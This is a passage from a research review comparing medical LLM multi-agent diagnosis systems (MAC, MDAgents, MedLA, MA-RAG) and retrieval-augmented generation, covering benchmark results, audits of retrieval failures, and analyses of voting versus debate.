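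In the third system, from *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), specialist agents test a diagnosis by editing the case. An agent might delete the low sodium from the tired man's description and ask for the diagnosis again. If the model's probability for Addison's disease fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the drop of 0.5 would mark sodium as important evidence. A separate score identifies edits that change the diagnosis to another disease. The agents see the most informative edits during their discussion. Unlike the other two studies, this one uses written cases and free-text diagnoses, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

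The table shows average accuracy, which is comparable only within a column. Times are in seconds per question on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the seven question sets in the MA-RAG study.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, seven question sets | Time in the MA-RAG study | Llama 3.1 8B, MedDDx | Qwen3-8B, three diagnosis sets | GPT-5 mini, three diagnosis sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.4% | 5.6 s | 36.9% | 37.1% | 50.7% |
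| Prompt with five examples | – | – | – | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Chain of thought | 55.7% | – | 38.5% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Self-consistency or majority vote | 56.7% | 28.0 s | 34.2% | 38.7% | 50.5% |
| One round of literature search | 56.8% | – | 34.7% (MedRAG toolkit on a 70B model) | – | – |
| Repeated search (TC-RAG) | 56.9% | 44.5 s | – | – | – |
| DyLAN, a general multi-agent system | – | – | 34.6% | – | – |
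| MedAgents | – | – | 36.5% | 36.6% | 50.2% |
| MDAgents | 58.2% | 146.2 s | 37.7% | 35.8% | 58.1% |
| MAC | – | – | – | 35.5% | 51.1% |
| The paper's own system | 62.2% (MA-RAG) | 70.7 s | 44.3% (MedLA) | 40.2% (counterfactual) | 62.1% (counterfactual) |

The paper's own system ranks first in every column. This is normal in the field and not a sign of dishonesty. Researchers spend months improving their own system and usually run the others with standard settings, and a new system that performs worse than the others is much less likely to appear in a paper. Comparisons among the older systems are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the winner, because nobody in these three studies had a particular reason to tune the older ones.

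Of the older systems in the table, only MDAgents clearly beats every simple prompt in any column, and only with GPT-5 mini. On MedDDx, chain of thought beat all three older multi-agent systems. MAC had the most disappointing results in the counterfactual study, where it beat the plain prompt on three of the seven base models and averaged 34.9% across all seven, compared with 36.3% for the plain prompt. In its developers' own test, though, MAC had clearly beaten plain GPT-4.

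MAC may still be useful despite these results. Its developers built it around GPT-4, whereas five of the seven models here have no more than about eight billion parameters and may handle long conversations poorly. On published case reports, which most resemble MAC's original test, GPT-5 mini scored 59.3% with MAC and 50.7% with the plain prompt, a difference of about four patients in a sample of 50. But DeepSeek-R1, another strong model, did slightly worse with MAC than without it on the same kind of case.

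### How far to trust the winners

The MedLA paper's figures for rival systems need the most caution, because Ma and colleagues took them from another paper instead of running the systems. The MedRAG toolkit's score comes from a different base model with 70 billion parameters, so we can't tell from its low score whether literature search would have helped Llama 3.1 8B. The majority voting scores are also odd. Voting scored 46.8% on MedQA, almost ten points below a single answer from the same model, when it would normally do at least as well. Elsewhere the same paper puts voting at 54.8% on MedQA. MedLA beats chain of thought, the strongest simple method, by 5.8 points on MedDDx, which is still a good result. It took about twice as long as voting to answer one set of questions.

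The samples in the counterfactual study are small, with the two largest models tested on only about 50 cases from each of the three sources. With GPT-5 mini, the new system scored ten points above the best simple prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of its leads with Qwen3-8B were significant either. The system also re-runs the model on many edited versions of each case, so it uses far more computation than a single prompt.

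In an ablation with Llama 3.1 8B, removing the editing step cut accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%. This suggests that the edits matter more than the discussion around them, but the drop was only six of 30 cases. The 30 cases also seem to have been unusually easy for the system, which scored 22.7% on the study's main sample of 100 case reports.

ER-Reason, one of the three sources, again shows how much examples can matter. It is a collection of emergency-room notes in which the recorded diagnosis is often just a symptom, such as fever of unknown cause. With examples, a model learns to answer at that level of detail. MedGemma, a medical model with only four billion parameters, scored 26.7% when its prompt included worked examples with reasoning, the same score as the counterfactual system with GPT-5 mini. You et al. give the same explanation.

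The MA-RAG study provides the best evidence against a strict version of the sceptical view, because it comes close to a compute-matched comparison. On MedXpertQA, self-consistency produced about 10,100 tokens per question and scored 15.7%, slightly below the plain prompt. MA-RAG produced about 12,800 tokens and scored 22.2%. A quarter more text is unlikely to explain a gain of 6.5 points, since self-consistency's repeated attempts brought no improvement over the plain prompt. However, the token count leaves out the retrieved documents that MA-RAG processes, and MA-RAG also uses a small extra model trained to recognise good answers. Without that model, its average over the seven question sets was 61.0%, still more than four points above self-consistency.

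In an ablation, the plain prompt averaged 55.4%, and letting the model refine its answers over several rounds raised that to 58.7%. Searching for the points of conflict brought it to 60.6%, and sorting the earlier answers brought it to 62.2%. Almost half of the gain therefore came from repeated refinement, which needs no retrieval. Refinement alone also beat MDAgents and every older retrieval method in the study.

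### MedRAG against MAC

None of these studies compares MAC with either of the systems called MedRAG, and it is unclear whether anyone has compared them under equal conditions. The counterfactual study includes MAC but no retrieval system. The MedLA and MA-RAG studies include literature search but not MAC. None of the studies includes the MedRAG copilot.

Two of the studies ran MDAgents on Qwen3-8B. In one, which used exam-style questions, one round of literature search scored 1.4 points below MDAgents. In the other, which used written cases, MAC scored 0.3 points below it. These gaps don't reliably show how search compares with MAC, because a method's rank can change completely between the two kinds of test.

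A proper test would run one base model on the same cases in four ways: alone, with retrieval, with discussion, and with both. Each version would get about the same number of tokens, and the markers would not know which version had produced each answer. MAC's 302 rare-disease cases come from published reports, so the MedRAG toolkit could find a report's abstract in PubMed unless the researchers removed it. Those cases would also be a poor fit for the copilot, which needs records of earlier patients with the same disease, because the set has only one patient per disease. The Singapore pain records would suit the copilot, and MAC could run on them too, but there are so few test patients that only a large difference would show.

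### How much does the base model matter?

Several of these studies let readers compare the effect of a better base model with that of a framework. In each row below, both gains are relative to the same weaker model with a plain prompt.

| Test | Gain from switching to a better model | Gain from adding a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Seven question sets | Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B: 9.3 points | MA-RAG: 6.8 points |
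| MedDDx, hardest level | Llama 3.1 8B to 70B: 11.2 points | MedLA: 11.1 points |
| Predicting death in hospital | DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4o: 9.1 points | ColaCare: 6.0 points |
| MedMASLab's 11 benchmarks | LLaVA 7B to Qwen 2.5 VL 7B: 7.8 points | ColaCare: 3.6 points |

The better model scores higher in every comparison in the table, though its lead on MedDDx is negligible. The table also shows the frameworks in a favorable light, since the results for MA-RAG and MedLA come from their own developers and ColaCare had the highest average of the ten multi-agent systems that Qian and colleagues tested. The hard questions in MedicalAgentsBench show the same pattern. When both models used chain of thought, o3-mini scored 13.3 points higher than GPT-4o-mini, whereas on any one base model the best and worst of the methods that Shao and colleagues added differed by at most six points.

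This supports the sceptics on choosing a system, because a published score reflects the base model more than the architecture, and comparing systems with different base models reveals very little about either architecture. It doesn't prove that the base model always matters most, since the size of the "model effect" depends on which models are compared. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter model with one four or nine times its size is a big change, while two leading models from the same year might differ by only a point or two.

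Gains from a better base model and gains from a framework can also add up. MA-RAG still added 5.5 points to Qwen3-32B, and MedLA added 10.1 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A framework that adds five points to a strong model would be worth having for a hospital that already uses the best model available. The strongest model in these comparisons was GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, so it is unclear whether the frameworks would add anything to the leading models of late 2026.

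## Does retrieval still help strong models?

If retrieval works by supplying facts that a model lacks, it should help less as models learn more medicine. Earlier results conflict. The MedRAG toolkit helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4 on exam questions, while *MRAG* reported larger gains for larger models. Both studies mainly scored final answers, which can't show whether the search found anything useful or whether the model used it.

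In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced each required fact from the search to the answer. (They are not the MDAgents team.) The paper's latest version, from December 2026, also includes GPT-5.4, which is stronger than GPT-5 mini.

### Following a fact from the search to the answer

The audit used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation site and 100 written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question has a list of "must-have statements", the facts that an adequate answer needs to contain. Clinicians had already marked these for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from experts' explanations, and a medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with its choices 81% of the time.

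Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answer every question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. They used a conventional retrieval method, running the MedRAG toolkit with clinical guidelines added to its collection. They searched with the question itself and put the top 16 passages in the prompt.

Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 annotations at three stages:

1. **Retrieval:** Medical students compared each passage with each must-have statement. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one statement, even partly.
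2. **Selection:** The students matched the references in each answer to the retrieved passages, to see which ones the model had cited.
3. **Answer:** Residents and clinical fellows judged whether each claim in the answer was true and whether the answer covered each must-have statement. They didn't know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval.

For the tired man with darkened skin, one must-have statement might be that low sodium and darkened skin together suggest failing adrenal glands. A passage that covered only tiredness would count as irrelevant.

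### Where the facts got lost

Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, or three to four per question on average, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. Together, the 16 passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements, so the search did not supply most of the required facts.

Coverage fell further at the next stage. The passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the must-have statements, and those that Llama cited covered 22.1%. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, and both gave references that the search hadn't returned. The researchers looked up a sample of these references and couldn't verify that all of them existed. Llama produced many more unverifiable references than GPT-4o.

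With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. This measure is strict, since one false claim fails a whole answer. The average share of must-have statements covered also fell, by up to 5.3 points. The size of the drop in factuality is uncertain, because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200 and the annotators agreed only moderately about which claims were factual. Still, retrieval did not make GPT-4o's answers more factual, which is the usual reason for adding it.

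The audit suggests two ways retrieval can lower accuracy. One is that irrelevant text gets into the answer. GPT-4o told a patient that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, and cited a study that used that dose to measure how the body handles the drug. The study did not address which dose was safe. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this in its answer. Across the audit, claims that cited irrelevant passages were less often true. The passages may not have caused the errors, because a difficult question could lead to both a poor search and a false claim.

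Retrieval can also make a model leave out things it knows. Answers were more likely to omit a must-have statement when the search had not found support for it or the model had not cited that support. More convincingly, some of the omitted facts had appeared when the same model answered the same question without retrieval. Perhaps a model given sources tends to keep to what they cover.

### Two repairs

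Kim and colleagues then tried two established fixes, one for the search and one for the choice of passages.

The first is query reformulation. The model answers the question without retrieval and uses its reasoning and draft answer as the search query. If the draft for the tired man mentioned adrenal failure, the model would search for that instead of his symptoms. It then answers again using the original question and the new passages.

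The second is evidence filtering. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages from the audit to classify whether a passage contains evidence needed for the answer. This filter checks the top 256 passages and gives the model the highest-ranked ones it accepts, up to 32 in the main tests. If it accepts none, the model answers without retrieved passages. The filter is far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.62 out of 1. F1 combines the share of accepted passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are accepted. GPT-4o scored 0.44 on the same task without special training.

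The table shows how much each kind of retrieval changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval. "Repaired" means with both fixes. The 2,374 exam questions come from five sets. The 1,278 JAMA cases were published in the *JAMA* family of journals, and each has four options for the diagnosis or the next step.

| Base model | Exam questions, no retrieval | Conventional | Repaired | JAMA cases, no retrieval | Conventional | Repaired |
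|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 | 55.1% | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 | 65.5% | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 | – | – | – |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 73.2% | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 | – | – | – |
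| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 | 85.4% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Repaired retrieval beat conventional retrieval for every model, but the two strongest models did best without retrieval. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points with conventional retrieval and 1.0 with repaired retrieval. Its 1.0-point loss on the exam questions could easily be due to chance, so repaired retrieval appears not to have helped GPT-5.4 or hurt it much.

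These exam sets don't include PubMedQA or BioASQ, the datasets of research questions on which the MedRAG toolkit made most of its gains. The results are therefore a better guide to whether retrieval helps with a patient's case.

On the exam questions, filtering alone improved Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.9 points over no retrieval, reformulation alone by 4.8, and the two together by 6.6. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, reformulation alone gained 2.4 points and the two together gained 2.6. Reformulation lets the model answer a second time, using passages chosen to match its first answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt, as some of MA-RAG's gain did. Kim and colleagues did not test a model that revised its first answer without retrieval.

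### The dermatology records

The study's most realistic test used 2,019 hospital dermatology consultations from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models read the doctor's notes up to the assessment, without the photographs, and listed possible diagnoses in their own words. These records have never been public, so the models can't have memorised them.

Llama 3.1 8B's first choice matched a documented diagnosis in 44.2% of cases without retrieval, 52.4% with conventional retrieval and 54.7% with the repaired version. The larger Llama improved from 58.7% to 64.0% with repaired retrieval but changed little with conventional retrieval. The smaller model gained more here than on the JAMA cases, and most of its gain came from conventional retrieval, possibly because it had no answer options to choose from and the passages may have suggested diseases to consider.

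Privacy rules required the records to stay on the hospital's own computers, so the researchers could not run GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 on them. We therefore don't know whether retrieval would help a leading model with these patients.

Two dermatology residents also reviewed the smaller Llama's lists for 40 of the patients, without knowing which method had produced each list. They found at least one reasonable diagnosis in the top three in 85% of cases with repaired retrieval, 75% with conventional retrieval and 72.5% with none. With so few patients, these differences could be due to chance. All three methods missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 cases.

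### Why the benefit shrinks

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what textbooks and research abstracts contain. If so, retrieved passages add little, but misleading ones can still do harm.

Simple arithmetic would produce part of this pattern even if strong and weak models handled retrieved text equally well. Let *a* be a model's accuracy without retrieval, *f* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. The change in accuracy is then:

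*f*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

A stronger model has fewer wrong answers for retrieval to fix and more right answers for it to spoil. Suppose retrieval fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 55% accuracy gains 9 points and loses 2.75, so it ends up about 6 points better. A model that starts at 85% gains 3 points and loses 4.25, so it ends up slightly worse. These rates are invented, but they give changes close to those of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 on the JAMA cases with repaired retrieval.

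Retrieval probably also corrects a smaller share of a strong model's errors, because those errors are less likely to come from missing textbook facts. Evidence filtering mainly reduces how often retrieval turns a correct answer into a wrong one, which may be why GPT-5.4 recovered most of its loss.

Query reformulation is also limited because the search depends on the model's first guess. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, but the model's draft favoured parvovirus B19, a viral infection. The search therefore used queries about parvovirus and returned no evidence for ehrlichiosis. If the draft diagnosis for the tired man were haemochromatosis, the second answer might likewise rest on several good passages about iron overload. The search mostly confirms a draft that is already right, and it can correct a wrong one only if the draft's reasoning at least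 points towards the right disease.

The researchers repeated part of the audit on 27 of the JAMA cases, using Llama 3.1 8B. The repaired search returned more relevant passages overall, but in six cases none of its top eight passages were relevant, compared with five cases for the conventional search. Even after filtering, 36.3% of the passages the model cited were irrelevant.

Retrieval can still help a strong model when the retrieved material is more specific. For example, the MedRAG copilot's graph raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 13 points on the Singapore pain patients.

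### New and local guidance

Kim and colleagues raise the strongest objection to their own results, which is that hospitals want retrieval mostly for information no model could have learned in training, such as a guideline that changed last month, a local protocol or a patient's own record. Public benchmarks rarely test retrieval of such information. A few recent studies do, and some of them include a control without retrieval.

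The largest study, Google's *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), generated patient scenarios from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, and measured how often Gemini models gave a fully acceptable answer. On 3,200 general scenarios, web search added only 0.8 points on average. It added 4.6 points on 630 scenarios about guidance revised after December 2025, and 4.2 points on international guidance that differs from American practice. Search helped most where the models' training was likely to be out of date or too focused on American practice, as expected if the reply is correct.

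The 4.6-point gain is still modest, and the models did much better when the researchers put the right guideline in the prompt. Short extracts also worked better than the full text. On the general scenarios, which cover settled medical knowledge, having the model write several answers and combine them added 2.2 points, more than search did.

A model may not use new guidance fully even when it has the right text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, covering 1,709 changes. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but included it completely in only 77.9%. An answer might recommend the new treatment but leave out a condition on who should get it. Many omissions were minor, since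 91.6% of the answers were clinically correct. Telling a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prioritise the new evidence barely raised its rate of complete answers, from 58.5% to 59.3%. The study involved no search, so any losses caused by search would add to these.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions about the German national guideline for mouth cancer, with and without access to the guideline. On a five-point accuracy scale, access raised Mistral Small's score by 0.94 points and GPT-5's by 0.30, though GPT-5's gain was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, but here GPT-5 already scored near the top of the scale without the guideline and had little room to improve.

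Retrieval reduced fabrication in every model, including the strong ones. The share of GPT-5's answers with a fabricated or contradictory claim fell from 28% to 4%. One reason is that the search was much easier than in Kim and colleagues' audit. It covered a single 156-page guideline instead of more than 50 million passages, and the top five retrieved passages contained the right section about 92% of the time. The researchers had also written the questions from the guideline, so it always contained the answer.

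These accuracy and invention scores come from a model judge, because the human experts could tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues admit that the judge may share the experts' bias. The guideline dates from March 2021, so the study tests models on detailed national guidance rather than on recent changes.

*The Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports a larger gain for a capable model, Gemini 2.5, whose score rose from 52.2% to 65.6% when it could search added medical texts. The benchmark's developers warn against reading much into this, because they already knew the questions when they chose the texts.

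None of these studies tests a hospital's own protocols, which are probably the material that a model is least likely to have seen.

### Rare cases and patients' own records

The largest gain for a strong model comes from rare cases. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 639 questions from published reports of patients for whom the standard guidelines were not enough. GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% correctly without retrieval and 82.2% with five retrieved reports. Many weaker models gained about as much, since a strong model has as much room to improve as a weak one when hardly any model knows the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, rose by 27.7 points.

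However, the searchable collection contained the report each question was based on, and the best search method ranked that report first 64.3% of the time. The researchers changed details such as the patient's age and other illnesses but kept the answer the same. Retrieval in this test was close to looking up the answer, as with the MedRAG toolkit on PubMedQA. A doctor whose patient has an unusual illness may find a similar report but can't count on it containing the answer. The 26-point gain is therefore best read as an upper limit. GPT-5.2 got about one question in ten wrong even when it was given the right report.

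Testing retrieval from a patient's own record requires a different control, because no model can know that patient's history without being given it. The practical alternative to searching the record is to put as much of it as possible in the prompt. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) argues that records are often too long for this, and that even when they fit, the prompt is slow and expensive to process and full of irrelevant text.

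Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, compared searching patients' notes by meaning with filling the prompt with recent notes. They used 508 questions about Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Searching by meaning found at least as many of the required facts, and the models processed 69% less text. Among the cheaper models, it raised the share of facts found by 18 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 Nano. More elaborate searching did not help further. When Claude Opus 4.7 searched step by step with tools, its share of facts found was 8 percentage points lower than when it read the recent notes.

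*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) also found that retrieval from records helped smaller models most, but that full notes were better for questions about how a patient's condition changed over time.

Neither study of patient records measured diagnostic accuracy, but an example from Cahoon and colleagues shows how a search could help with diagnosis. For a patient with a cough and shortness of breath, the search found the most recent lung-function test in the record. Medical training could not have given the model this result, because it is specific to the patient.

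## Does the discussion itself add anything?

A panel of language models acting as doctors and reading the same written case can't bring in facts the models never had, as retrieval can, so its gains must come from using several answers instead of one. The panel may gain simply by taking more samples from the model, by including different models that make different mistakes, or by combining the answers better than a simple vote would, for example through a supervisor that reads them all. The agents may also improve their answers in response to one another, and only this fourth source of gains needs a discussion.

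Comparing a panel with a single plain answer measures the combined effect of all four. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 separate them at least partly.

### What voting does without any discussion

Suppose three doctors answer independently, each is right with probability *p*, and those who are wrong all give the same wrong answer. The majority is right when at least two of them are, which happens with probability:

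*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three doctors make errors independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy when each doctor is usually right and lowers it when each is usually wrong. If all three always make the same errors, the majority is right exactly as often as one doctor.

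Voting helps more in free-text diagnosis, because wrong answers can be spread across many diseases. If three doctors were each independently right 40% of the time, no two wrong doctors named the same disease, and the panel broke ties at random, the panel would be right 49.6% of the time.

An average score also doesn't show how errors are distributed across patients. A model that scores 60% overall might be right 90% of the time on half of the patients and 30% of the time on the other half. If its wrong answers for each patient are always the same, a majority vote over three answers would score 97.2% on the first half and 21.6% on the second, for an average of 59.4%. This may be why self-consistency gained so little in several of the comparisons above.

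Giving the agents different roles does little to make their errors independent. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of two agents running on the same model. It was 0.69 when the agents had the same specialist role and 0.65 when they had different roles.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) splits debate into two parts, collecting several answers and letting the agents communicate. Majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains. With one small Qwen model, voting raised average accuracy across seven tests from 72.1% to 76.9%, but accuracy on the professional medicine questions rose only from 78.7% to 79.4%.

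They explain this by comparing debate to a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. If agents find right and wrong arguments equally persuasive, each exchange moves about as many votes towards the error as away from it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the first-round vote under certain conditions. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the agents. In practice, the benefit of debate depends on whether an agent with the right diagnosis is harder to persuade to change its answer than an agent with the wrong one.

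### Who changes their mind?

In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of MedAgents with three specialists, one round of consultation and nine calls per question. They recorded each specialist's vote after its own analysis and again after it read the shared report. They compared this with self-consistency using five samples.

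The researchers ran three open models on MedQA and on a set of Vietnamese exam questions:

| Questions and base model | Self-consistency | Vote before consultation | Answer after consultation | At least one specialist right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen3-32B | 86.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| MedQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 67.1% | 80.9% |
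| Vietnamese, Qwen3-32B | 71.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese, Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 76.6% |
| Vietnamese, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 47.9% | 49.1% | 68.5% |

Consultation never changed accuracy by more than 1.2 points from the vote before it, and it never clearly beat self-consistency. The comparison wasn't compute-matched, but it favoured the panel, which used 1.4 to 2.1 times as many tokens. The correct answer was often among those proposed, but discussion didn't lead the panel to choose it. The last column shows how much a perfect chooser could have gained.

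The reason is that dissenting specialists gave up right answers almost as often as wrong ones. When the specialists split two to one, a dissenter with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59–72% of cases, and a dissenter with a wrong answer switched in 63–78%. If two specialists diagnosed the tired man with haemochromatosis and the third said Addison's disease, the third would probably switch to haemochromatosis.

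When exactly one of the three specialists had the right answer at first, the panel's final answer was wrong in 65–78% of cases. Even without discussion, a plain vote would overrule a lone specialist whenever the other two agreed. Discussion led the panel to adopt the lone specialist's correct answer in some cases, but it must also have turned a similar number of correct majority answers into wrong ones, because overall accuracy hardly changed.

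Each step passed on only about the first 500 characters of an analysis, so the agents may have had too little to read. Nguyen Van and colleagues tested this on the Vietnamese questions by showing the agents one another's full analyses, and a lone correct specialist still gave way about two times in three.

They also tried consulting only when fewer than four of the five self-consistency samples agreed. This was no better than self-consistency alone in five of the six pairings of model and test. In the sixth, the weakest model gained two points on the Vietnamese questions. If discussion helps on any exam questions, it is probably the ones the model is least sure about.

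Other panels overrule correct minorities too. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a model to audit 14,400 runs of six medical multi-agent systems. In 5.1% of the runs, a correct minority view lost to a wrong consensus. In one, an agent in a radiology role identified enlarged fluid spaces on a brain scan, two others read them as normal, and the summary kept the majority's reading. The rate was about 4% in the first round of summaries and decisions and 17–19% in the second and third rounds. Part of that rise is probably due to the mix of cases, since a panel that agrees at once doesn't need a second round.

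The auditor also found agents repeating their initial views in 98% of runs instead of going back to the evidence. A single repetition was enough to count the whole run, so the figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The auditor was also somewhat strict. Medical experts checked 400 of its judgements and found 48 false alarms and six misses.

### MAC's cases with a newer model

MAC's large lead over plain GPT-4 dates from an older generation of models. Almasoud took the first-visit versions of the same 302 rare-disease cases and gave them to GPT-5.1 in four arrangements:

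| Arrangement | How it works | Accuracy score | Right disease mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Names one diagnosis straight away | 48.5% | – |
| Hierarchical | A resident lists three diseases, a senior resident cuts the list to two, and an attending physician picks one | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Collaborative | A pathologist, an internist and a radiologist work separately, and a chairman combines their opinions | 49.8% | 51.3% |
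| Adversarial | A proposer names a disease, a critic attacks it, the proposer replies, and a judge decides | 27.3% | 44.0% |

The best panel beat the single agent by 1.5 points, or four or five more exact diagnoses out of 302, which could easily be due to chance. This comparison wasn't compute-matched either, since the panels made three or four calls per case and the single agent made one. The extra calls barely improved the results.

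The last column shows how often the right disease appeared anywhere in the agents' messages. Subtracting the accuracy score from this figure gives a rough measure of how often the right disease came up but the panel's final answer was a different one. The gap was 1.5 points for the chairman's panel and 16.7 points, or one case in six, for the adversarial panel.

The mention count in one column comes from a strict keyword search, while the accuracy score in the other accepts synonyms and gives half marks for a closely related disease. An accuracy of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the patients got the right diagnosis. Both differences make the gap between the columns look smaller, so the adversarial panel probably discarded more correct diagnoses than the figures show.

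Almasoud had told the critic to find contradicting evidence however strong the diagnosis was. Given a correct diagnosis of Addison's disease, the critic would still have to object, perhaps by pointing out that iron overload also darkens the skin, and the judge might believe it. Scores fell most in the categories where the single agent did best. On allergic diseases, the average fell from 10 out of 10 to 4, although each category has only about nine cases. This is good evidence against compulsory disagreement but much weaker evidence against discussion in general, because doctors in a real meeting can say that they agree.

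GPT-5.1 also marked the answers. Any leniency towards its own answers should affect all four arrangements about equally, so it casts more doubt on the level of the scores than on their order. A bigger limitation is that Almasoud didn't test MAC itself. In the collaborative panel, the arrangement most like a team meeting, the specialists never read one another's opinions. Three other ways of organising GPT-5.1 didn't clearly beat one direct answer on MAC's cases, but MAC's rounds of feedback might do better or worse.

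### Panels of different models

Models from different companies should have fewer errors in common than copies of one model do. Yuan and colleagues tested this with their rebuilt MAC, using OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as doctors. All the doctors had the same generic instructions, so different roles couldn't explain the results. Unless stated otherwise, o4-mini was the supervisor.

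They used 498 RareBench cases, including the 40 in the small MME set, and 165 cases from DiagnosisArena:

| Set-up | RareBench, top-1 | RareBench, Recall@10 | MME only, top-1 | DiagnosisArena, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.81% | 53.07% | 10.0% | 32.12% |
| Gemini alone | 37.58% | 56.41% | 30.0% | 20.00% |
| Claude alone | 29.35% | 55.42% | 2.5% | 19.39% |
| Three o4-mini doctors | 32.73% | 52.33% | 15.0% | 35.76% |
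| Three Gemini doctors | 36.63% | 51.93% | 35.0% | 33.94% |
| Three Claude doctors | 33.32% | 57.06% | 35.0% | 32.73% |
| One of each | 39.31% | 61.35% | 40.0% | 36.36% |

The mixed panel comes first in every column, but its lead in top-1 accuracy is small. It beat Gemini alone by about nine cases in 498 on RareBench, and the panel of o4-mini doctors by one case in 165 on DiagnosisArena. Panels made up of copies of the same model were unreliable, and three Gemini doctors did worse on RareBench than Gemini alone.

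The mixed panel's lead is larger in Recall@10, at more than four points over the next best set-up, as one would expect if different models help mainly by suggesting different diseases. But pooling suggestions doesn't require a conversation. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a version in which the three models answered separately and a program merged their lists, or one in which a single model got the same amount of computation. Their results therefore support mixing models but can't show that discussion between them is necessary.

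The supervisor also makes the results of one-company panels harder to interpret. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini and Claude each scored about 20% alone and about 33% as a one-company panel supervised by o4-mini. But o4-mini scored 32% by itself, so it may simply have been supplying the answers.

That explanation can't fully account for the results on MME. Claude alone ranked the right disease first in one of the 40 cases and o4-mini alone did so in four, but a panel of three Claude doctors supervised by o4-mini did so in 14. When Claude was also the supervisor, so that every agent was the same model, the panel still ranked the right disease first in 11. Claude alone listed the right disease in its top ten in 17 of the 40 cases, so the panel probably gained mainly by moving it up the list. Further attempts, longer reasoning and discussion could each have done that. The 40 cases also cover only 17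 diseases, so getting better at recognising one disease can raise the score in several cases.

### A rescue and a defeat

Two of Yuan and colleagues' cases show a mixed panel changing its mind in opposite directions.

In the first case, a patient had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The o4-mini doctor didn't list the right disease, a rare syndrome that causes gaps in the ribs, but the Gemini doctor ranked it third. The supervisor then asked the panel to give more weight to diseases that always affect the chest, and the o4-mini doctor ranked it first. Neither o4-mini alone nor a panel of o4-mini doctors had listed it.

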